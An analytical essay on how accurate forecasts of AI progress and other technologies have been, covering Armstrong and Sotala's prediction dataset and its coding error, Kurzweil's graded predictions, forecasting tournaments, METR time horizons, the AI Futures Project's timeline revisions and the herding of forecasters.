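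Armstrong and Sotala found that the predictions often differed by fifty years or more, but that many put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Graphs of the expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign of experts adding anything. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, which they took as a hint that newer predictions suffered from the same errors.

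That last step doesn't work, for a reason set out in AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Short predictions fail sooner than long ones, so any collection of failed predictions will contain too many short ones. Imagine that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 three people each predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years:

| Length of prediction | Number made | Number that had failed by the end of 2010 |
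|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 | 3 |
| 20 years | 3 | 2 |
| 30 years | 3 | 1 |

Forecasting habits never changed in this example, yet the failed predictions have shorter time horizons on average than the full set. If the failed predictions in a real dataset look just like the full set, forecasting habits probably did change.

AI Impacts split its version of the dataset at the year 2000 and found that people making predictions before and after then expected AI in a similar number of years. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI was only 0.13. Most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of one another, so they are weak evidence about longer periods, but they suggest that the expected wait did not shrink much as the years passed.

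It is tempting to conclude that they were just picking a comfortable number. Twenty years is soon enough to interest an audience and late enough that the forecaster may have retired before anyone checks. But a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still be twenty years away every time. Take the simple curve from the discussion of AI Impacts' calculations, where the chance that AI takes longer than *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*m*). If *s* years have already passed without AI, the chance of waiting at least another *t* years is

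2^(−(*s*+*t*)/*m*) ÷ 2^(−*s*/*m*) = 2^(−*t*/*m*)

which does not depend on *s*. With *m* = 20, the median is 20 years away at the start and still 20 years away after a decade of waiting. Such a forecaster is not being dishonest, though they have apparently learned nothing from ten years of research that would change their mind about the pace.

### The misread column

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. The published dataset had no column for whether each person was an expert, but it had columns for how they had arrived at their prediction, such as a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts, and 33 were not. Sotala agreed that this label had probably been mistaken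 for a record of who was an expert.

"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who offered an intuition without further argument and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general AI, was classified this way, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Five people, including Good and Kurzweil, were listed as both experts and non-experts. Grace thought about ten of the 95 entries were plainly wrong and another thirty were dubious for other reasons.

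So the study actually compared predictions based on expert intuition with all the others and found little difference, which is a much less interesting result. Kurzweil expects AI at about the same time whether or not he mentions computer hardware.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' occupations, and Grace published his figures. The last column below, from AI Impacts' dataset, gives the median year by which forecasters implied that human-level AI was more likely than not.

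| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Expert predictions differed from non-expert ones, contrary to the claim that nobody could tell them apart. People outside the field gave far later dates than AI researchers, and researchers working on general intelligence gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers. But the groups are tiny. The percentages are consistent with 7 of 13 predictions by AGI researchers, 6 of 22 by other AI researchers, 7 of 15 by futurists and 1 of 8 by everyone else, so changing one prediction in the last group could have doubled its share.

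These differences also don't show that the experts were more accurate. The AGI researchers may have known something that others didn't, or they may just have been optimists from the start. Most of the predictions made since 2000 haven't come due, so they can't settle which group was more accurate. Seven predictions that AI researchers made before 2000 have a median date of 1988, which was too early, but most of them come from the field's first decades.

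The predictions still cluster around twenty years, but less strongly. Armstrong still saw the cluster among AGI researchers, futurists and other AI researchers, although in the last group predictions of more than 75 years were nearly as common. The wide disagreement remains in full, since it never depended on who counted as an expert. When forecasts for the same event differ by fifty years, most of them must be far from correct, even if the median turns out to be close.

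### Do experts predict AI within their own lifetimes?

A popular joke about AI forecasters is that they always expect human-level AI to arrive just before they die. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, turned this into the "Maes-Garreau law" in 2007. The idea came partly from Pattie Maes of MIT, who had collected public predictions that people would one day download their minds into computers. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the people making these predictions all expected the technology around their own seventieth birthday. Kelly heard this second-hand, and nobody kept the data. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, he admitted that he had not looked at many other predictions to confirm his law.

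Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts instead compared forecasters' ages with how many years away they predicted AI to be. If people tended to predict AI near the end of their lives, a thirty-year-old would expect it in about fifty years and a sixty-year-old in about twenty, so the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, which is practically zero.

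These tests don't rule out the milder claim that many experts expect to live to see human-level AI. They probably do, but fear of death isn't needed to explain it. Experts tend to predict AI about twenty years ahead, and most people who are still working can expect to live that long. AI Impacts also notes that the law might hold for mind uploading, which would save the forecaster's life more directly than human-level AI would. It is a mistake to apply Maes's finding about uploading to human-level AI.

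### Grading Kurzweil

Armstrong and Sotala recommended checking people's predictions about smaller developments on the way to human-level AI, since a good record on those is some evidence of good judgement. Kurzweil is the obvious candidate for this check because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019, mostly about computers and how people would use them.

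He graded the first list himself in 2010, counting 147 predictions for 2009 and judging 127 of them, or 86%, correct or essentially correct. Armstrong divided the same material into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a scale from true to false. Their verdicts were split about evenly between right and wrong. The grades evidently depend a good deal on how generously the grader reads phrases like "most people" or "widely used", and the person who wrote them is not the best judge of that.

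Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) used Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They concluded from these cases that experts tend to be overconfident, but that explicit models do better than expert judgement alone. The second finding favours Kurzweil, because he at least extrapolates from measured trends. An even split is also a respectable result for detailed predictions made ten years ahead.

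The second list did much worse. In 2020 Armstrong divided the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false. Kurzweil had written both lists at the same time and with the same method, so the longer horizon is the natural explanation, although the graders were different people and may have been stricter. Some predictions probably failed only because the technology arrived late, which matters more to readers who want to know when technologies will arrive than to those who want to know which ones will.

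None of this directly tests Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045. He published that date forty years in advance, twice the horizon at which the volunteers found most of his predictions false. Forecasters predict steady progress, such as improvement in hardware, relatively well, as Armstrong and Sotala observed. But better hardware leads to human-level AI on schedule only if no new ideas are needed.

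## How forecasts of AI progress have scored since 2022

Grading Kurzweil's predictions requires deciding what terms like "widely used" mean. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly asked for probabilities on questions with resolution criteria fixed in advance, and some of those questions have now resolved. Most of them covered three years or less, so they test short-range forecasting rather than the forecasting of a singularity. Most groups underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests, which is evidence against the usual complaint that people close to AI overestimate its short-term progress.

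### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

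By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The biggest surprises were about AI. Three concerned scores on sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

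| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, though both groups did poorly. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of about 0.84 and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The four outcomes aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models probably caused all of them. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent.

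Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

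The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate, and in every one of these cases they expected faster progress. Specialists may simply be optimistic about their own fields, which would make their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast and less accurate when it is slow. Their greater accuracy on AI is therefore weak evidence that they understood AI better.

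The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most accurate group in the tournament outscored the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

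Individual forecasters beat neither of two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The group median may have beaten the first rule, but it did not beat the second. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. These results are a good reason to start from the trend when forecasting next year's figures, but the trend is much less helpful for forecasting a singularity, which most accounts describe as a break in the trend.

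### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The organisers also wanted to know whether short-run accuracy could help settle arguments about the distant future, since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100. The most accurate participants shared no view of long-run risk that readers would have reason to prefer. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore doesn't support trusting the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk on the basis of their short-run record, or the experts' estimates on the basis of their better results on the AI benchmarks.

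Forecasting skill may still help at long range, because a real correlation of moderate size could easily have gone undetected. Thirty-eight questions, only some of them about AI, give an imprecise measure of skill, and imprecise measurement pulls a correlation towards zero. If the true correlation were 0.3 but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, the observed correlation would be about 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. Among 169 people, chance alone usually produces correlations up to about that size.

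The tournament compared accuracy with beliefs about risk, and a survey by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest allows a similar comparison for dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 413 people made forecasts for 2025. Their median date for human-level machine intelligence, defined as AI better than humans at every cognitive task, was 2030. Taken together, their forecasts of benchmark scores were about right, which the project said would "naively" suggest AI is on track for 2030. But forecasters whose median date was after 2030 did about as well as the others, so the same reasoning would also suggest AI is on track for their later dates.

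More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he hasn't.

### Milestones, coding problems and time horizons

AI Impacts ran a survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that respondents expected AI to need years to write a high-school history essay or to answer easily googled questions better than an expert. AI reached the essay milestone almost immediately. The question-answering milestone is harder to score because the result depends on which expert AI must beat and how much a confident wrong answer counts against it.

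*The AI Risk Spectrum* also describes two contests in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked forecasters to predict benchmark scores. The forecasters guessed too low in both the 2021 contest and the follow-up for 2023, and AI experts guessed even lower. In the tournament, the experts had come closer than the superforecasters, so these records don't establish which group is better at forecasting AI, but the forecasts were too low in all of them. The paper's broader claim that AI has surprised experts for over a decade needs more caution, because people remember milestones that arrived early better than ones that are late.

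The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, has made the same error more recently. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of that forecast.

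The experts' error is smaller than the percentages make it seem. A reader of that post pointed out that the test set contained only 15 problems, so the 33% score means five correct answers and the experts' 14% forecast means about two. At the time of the survey, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. The experts were still wrong, but each problem changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

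In the spring of 2026, LEAP also asked about time horizons, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. If that horizon is three hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person three hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

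The Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey on 20 April, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. It asked how long the longest horizon would be by the end of 2026, and the median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

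The horizon would have to double about every seven months to grow from 1.5 hours to the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it kept doubling at that rate after the Mythos result, it would reach about 6.5 hours by then, so the experts' median will probably be too low.

The panel's longer-term forecast is odder, because it implies that progress will soon slow to about a quarter of its current pace. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Since the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, the horizon would then double only once every two and a half to three and a quarter years. The experts may have reasons to expect this, such as a shortage of chips or money, but it seems more likely that they forecast the next few months from the trend and later years from a general feeling that things take time. The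 median superforecaster said 2028, so the group that was more sceptical about AI in 2022 is now less sceptical than the experts, at least on this question.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. The heads of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. When they said "six months", six to 18 months would have been a good forecast. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the finding supports his earlier position, and he chose which forecasts to compare. He also judged his own forecasts for the end of 2026 too slow.

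### From test scores to effects in the world

Forecasters can accurately predict how AI systems will do on tests and still misjudge their effects in the world. The forecasters in the AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks for 2025, but they underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated the growth in public concern about AI.

The AI Futures Project's own staff had similarly mixed results. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of the 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, 41st. These are good placings, but the project listed only staff who agreed to share their names. The named staff did especially well in predicting that public concern would grow slowly. Their worst errors were in expecting too much progress on two benchmarks, one for software engineering and one for AI research. The project's 2026 survey closed to new forecasts in January and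 covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Most of it can't be scored until the year is over.

The same project wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows before the end of the year. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. By August 2026, the project itself estimated that the world was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

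The predictions behind that figure varied widely in accuracy. The scenario had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, which the project concluded had not happened. The scenario's largest error was on public concern about AI. The project also found progress well behind the scenario on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of AI developers, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The percentage depends on which measures the graders include and how they combine them, and the project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from its latest grading.

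The AI Futures Project also graded its own forecasts, as Kurzweil did before outside volunteers gave him a much lower score. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its own predictions from the year before. Self-grading can be honest, and the AI Futures Project is unusually open about its misses, but a score deserves more weight when the forecaster didn't choose the questions or judge the answers.

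Benchmark results and real-world effects diverge partly because AI systems are much better at some kinds of task than others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work. The same model could therefore have a horizon 40 to 60 times longer on the first kind of task than on the second. A forecaster who predicts METR's results perfectly might still have little idea how much of an ordinary job AI can do.

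### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times, moving them both earlier and later. When it published *AI 2027*, the project treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding, although some authors expected it later. In December 2025 it moved its dates later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario and that his own forecast was now "around 2030". The project's new model gave May 2031 for the automation of coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る* (一色, 2026), an article on a Japanese technology site.

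In August 2026 the dates moved slightly earlier. By then the project preferred to forecast from uplift, and its simplest version of the method fits on one line. The forecasters assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now *u*, doubles in this sense every *d* months, and has to reach *U* before AI can replace human programmers, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)) months

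Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *d* = 5 and *U* = 20, which give about 21 months, or May 2028. Nobody knows *u* precisely, and two sources for it give dates about two and a half years apart. Anthropic employees put it at about 4 on average in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2, and the lower figure would push the date back to spring 2030. METR thought its own result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, while the project suspected that Anthropic's staff were overestimating.

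METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In a post on 10 November, they forecast that AI would probably reach the "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone in 2027. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

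| Forecast published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI automates coding | 2027 as the most likely year |
| December 2025 | AI automates coding | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 (all authors) |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

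The milestones differ between rows, so subtracting one date from another doesn't give the exact size of a revision. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which makes them earlier than they would be if they allowed for a pause.

Lifland and colleagues checked the November result with several other methods, and most of the answers fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on METR's report, on Anthropic's account of how much of its research AI now does, or on what employees say about their own productivity. If those sources overstate the speed-up, most of the methods will be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

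Metaculus has moved its dates much further over a longer period. In its review of forecasts, 80,000 Hours reported that the average Metaculus forecast for AGI had fallen from 50 years away to five within four years. Four years of that drop are just time passing, so the forecast date moved about 41 years earlier. Metaculus analysed its record on AI questions that had resolved and found that its combined forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. It also disputed a claim that its forecasts on yes-or-no questions were little better than chance. But a good record on resolved questions doesn't explain why the same community's date for AGI moved so far in four years.

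### Learning from evidence or from each other

Many people changed their forecasts within weeks of METR's report. Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) wrote on the American news site Defense One that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had been warning that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) quotes him saying that he now goes to lectures by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks it might happen in the next 18 months. Hinton planned to pass that warning on to European leaders.

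Hinton may well be right to listen to Christiano, who has studied the question closely, but people who hear the same warning from both men have not heard two independent opinions. Suppose two experts each start at 20%, read the same report and move to 50%. Each expert's odds have risen fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. A listener who also starts at 20% and treats the two revisions as separate evidence will multiply the odds by four twice and reach 80%. The listener should reach only 50%, because both revisions came from the same report.

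Forecasters sometimes build each other's opinions into their numbers more directly. In the August update, surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that uplift minus one was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, who both thought the true figure was longer. In the simple formula, that choice adds about six months to his forecast. The correction was reasonable and he explained it openly, but if he and Lifland later give similar dates, some of that agreement will come from the deference.

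It is easier to recognise learning when a forecaster has written down beforehand how surprising a result would be. Less than three months before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Imagine someone who had put 20% on a faster view of AI progress, and suppose that the faster view gave such a result a 40% chance. Seeing it would raise their confidence in that view to

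(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.04) ≈ 71%

The evidence can therefore justify a large, sudden revision. Its proper size depends on how much one trusts METR's measurement. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure near the bottom of that range would have been much closer to the model's prediction.

Admitting a mistake is also more informative when the person explains what it was. The Redwood researcher wrote that he had expected time horizons on easily checked tasks to be about four times longer than on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times longer. Other people can check that claim and decide whether it should change their own forecasts, which they can't do with a statement like "I was seriously wrong."

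Forecasters should also revise only the forecasts that the new evidence bears on. Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings on how far AI is speeding up AI research at one company, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he thinks people are updating too quickly. Many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that this would quickly produce systems that outdo experts in every other field, because those fields may need data that AI researchers can't easily collect. METR's report doesn't address that doubt, so it shouldn't move these people's dates for superintelligence very much. Anyone who moved their dates for automated AI research and superintelligence forward by the same amount was relying on an assumption about how the two are connected.

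A long run of revisions in the same direction also suggests that forecasters are absorbing evidence too slowly, though a short run can be bad luck. A forecaster who expects to give an event a 50% chance next year should already give it about 50% now, since they shouldn't expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average. Metaculus's fall from 50 years to five looks like an example of slow updating. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought many of the people who changed their forecasts after METR's report were correcting an earlier failure to update, and should have done so months before. He also worried that some were now going too far, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

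The AI Futures Project does better on this test because it moved its forecast later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. But others moved the same way both times. In January 2026, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said that many other people had also pushed their dates back over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were (comment from the *Guardian*, relayed in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*). By November, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) described many people in AI and AI safety as having "coalesced" around the view that superintelligence is imminent. People would move together like this whether they were following the same evidence or following each other.

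LEAP's organisers asked the same panel twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. If panel members had mainly been copying each other, these larger changes would probably not have split so evenly between rises and falls. The second survey ended six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so it can't show how the panel would have reacted to that report.

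To separate learning from imitation properly, researchers would have to collect private forecasts before a major result came out. They would then show everyone the result, and also show a randomly chosen half other people's revised forecasts. Any extra change in that half's forecasts would measure how much they were following others. If there were none, the result itself would explain why both halves changed their forecasts.

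## How experts have done with other technologies, and when expertise helps

A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum poll could not settle on a median year for AGI, so they used a random number generator to pick one within the poll's limit of 275 years ahead. The first draw gave 2158 and the second gave 2083. The commenter saw no way to tell which was the better guess, and asked whether anyone had ever predicted with any accuracy when scientists would solve a research problem or when a fundamentally new technology would appear.

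Several researchers have checked old technology forecasts against what happened. Forecasters have done fairly well at predicting whether a technology would arrive, at least in some fields, but much worse at predicting when.

The commenter didn't really believe in the random number generator either. In the same comment, they put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. Ten of the generator's 275 numbers give a year in that period, so it implies a chance of 3.6%, more than 360 times as high. Someone that confident must think that knowing about AI improves a forecast, at least for the next ten years.

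### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight technologists to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, and a 3 meant one that might still happen. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, the threshold for accuracy.

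Whether 45% is a good result depends on how confident the forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, used a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations to interpret it. Kahn and Wiener described those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, so their chances ran from about 17% to 83%. If they thought everything on the main list was more likely than that, they gave each of the 100 innovations a chance above 83%. On this reading, they were very overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that reviews of past forecasts often find the same problem, with the true value falling outside the experts' stated range too frequently.

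About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, but no more than half were right in any of the other eight fields. The panel gave some of its best ratings to forecasts of widespread computer use in business and satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of its worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967 and its costs were falling.

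Other fields had steady trends too. The economist John Kay, looking back at the same book, argued that someone who projected the 1966 pace of change forward would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics. So extrapolation worked in the field where the trend continued, but a reader in 1967 could not be sure which field that would be.

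The 80% success rate for computing forecasts may not apply to AI, even though AI is a branch of computing. The computing forecasts that came true were mostly about cheaper and more widespread uses of machines that already existed. Simon's prediction of human-level AI within twenty years, made in the same decade, failed.

### Whether and when

Forecasts of a singularity usually name a year, which is the part past forecasters have found hardest to get right. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine features of a forecast, such as its method and time horizon, affected its accuracy. Their rule for success was demanding. According to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, the event had to occur within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either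 side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed if the event came between 2014 and 2026. Kurzweil's forecast of 2045, published forty years ahead, would succeed if the singularity came between 2033 and 2057.

Even with that much leeway, only 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14% of longer-range forecasts did. Fye and colleagues excluded the few forecasts that looked more than twenty years ahead, a range that includes many predicted singularity dates.

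A random number generator might have done better or worse than 14%, depending on its range. Suppose an event will happen in exactly 20 years. Under the 30% rule, any guess from 16 to 28 years counts as a hit. A generator that draws from 1 to 275 will hit 13 times in 275, or about 5% of the time, while one that draws from 1 to 50 will hit 26% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the real forecasters, because some of their events had not happened at all, so no guess at the year could have succeeded. Still, much of the skill in predicting when a technology will arrive may lie in knowing the rough range, which a person has to choose for the generator.

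Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest number of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, came closest on the date. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Surveys of AI researchers are mostly about timing, which experts predict less well.

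Forecasters were also as likely to predict an event too late as too early, so simply adding ten years to a forecast can't fix it. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* says technology forecasters' reputation for optimism is broadly deserved, but notes that computers and wireless telephones did better than even some of their inventors expected.

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more positive result. They collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A technology counted if a complete system had passed its tests anywhere in the world, if a company offered it for sale, or if someone was using it, even experimentally. The scientists could also give partial credit. The average score was 0.76.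 In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), they presented this to NATO as evidence that long-term forecasting can guide research spending.

Their test was easier than the one Fye and colleagues used because it ignored dates within the period. A technology that appeared in 2001 counted the same as one that appeared in 2020. The forecasters often hedged, for example by saying that something might be possible if research went well, and Kott and Perconti turned these hedges into flat predictions. This gave hedged forecasts too much blame when they failed and too much credit when they came true. Some of the forecasts also contradicted each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another said that no ground or air vehicle would have one, so one of the two was likely to be right whatever happened.

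Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that nobody had forecast, which they considered a far more serious omission. A forecaster could therefore score perfectly on drones and guided shells while missing the most important invention of the period. Similarly, a forecaster might be right about every ordinary AI product and still miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

But their results show the same pattern as Albright's. The 38 forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. They calculated that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

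Kott and Perconti also mention two smaller results. In 1981, a group of forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right, a score that someone tossing a coin would match or beat only about 5% of the time. The TechCast project forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrial countries. At a ten-year horizon, its average errors were about three years in one direction and one year in the other. This is much better than random, but a technology ten years from widespread use has usually been invented already.

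### Experts against trend lines

The clearest comparison of experts with simple formulas comes from energy. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared two sets of cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. One set came from experts whom researchers had previously asked about future costs, and the other from applying two standard formulas to the data available in various past years.

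One formula, known as Moore's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The other, Wright's law, assumes that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

cost after *x* units = cost of the first unit × *x*^(−*b*)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If that factor is 0.8, every doubling cuts the cost by 20%, and three doublings cut it to about 51% of its original level. Someone using Wright's law to predict the cost in a particular year also has to predict how much the industry will have produced by then.

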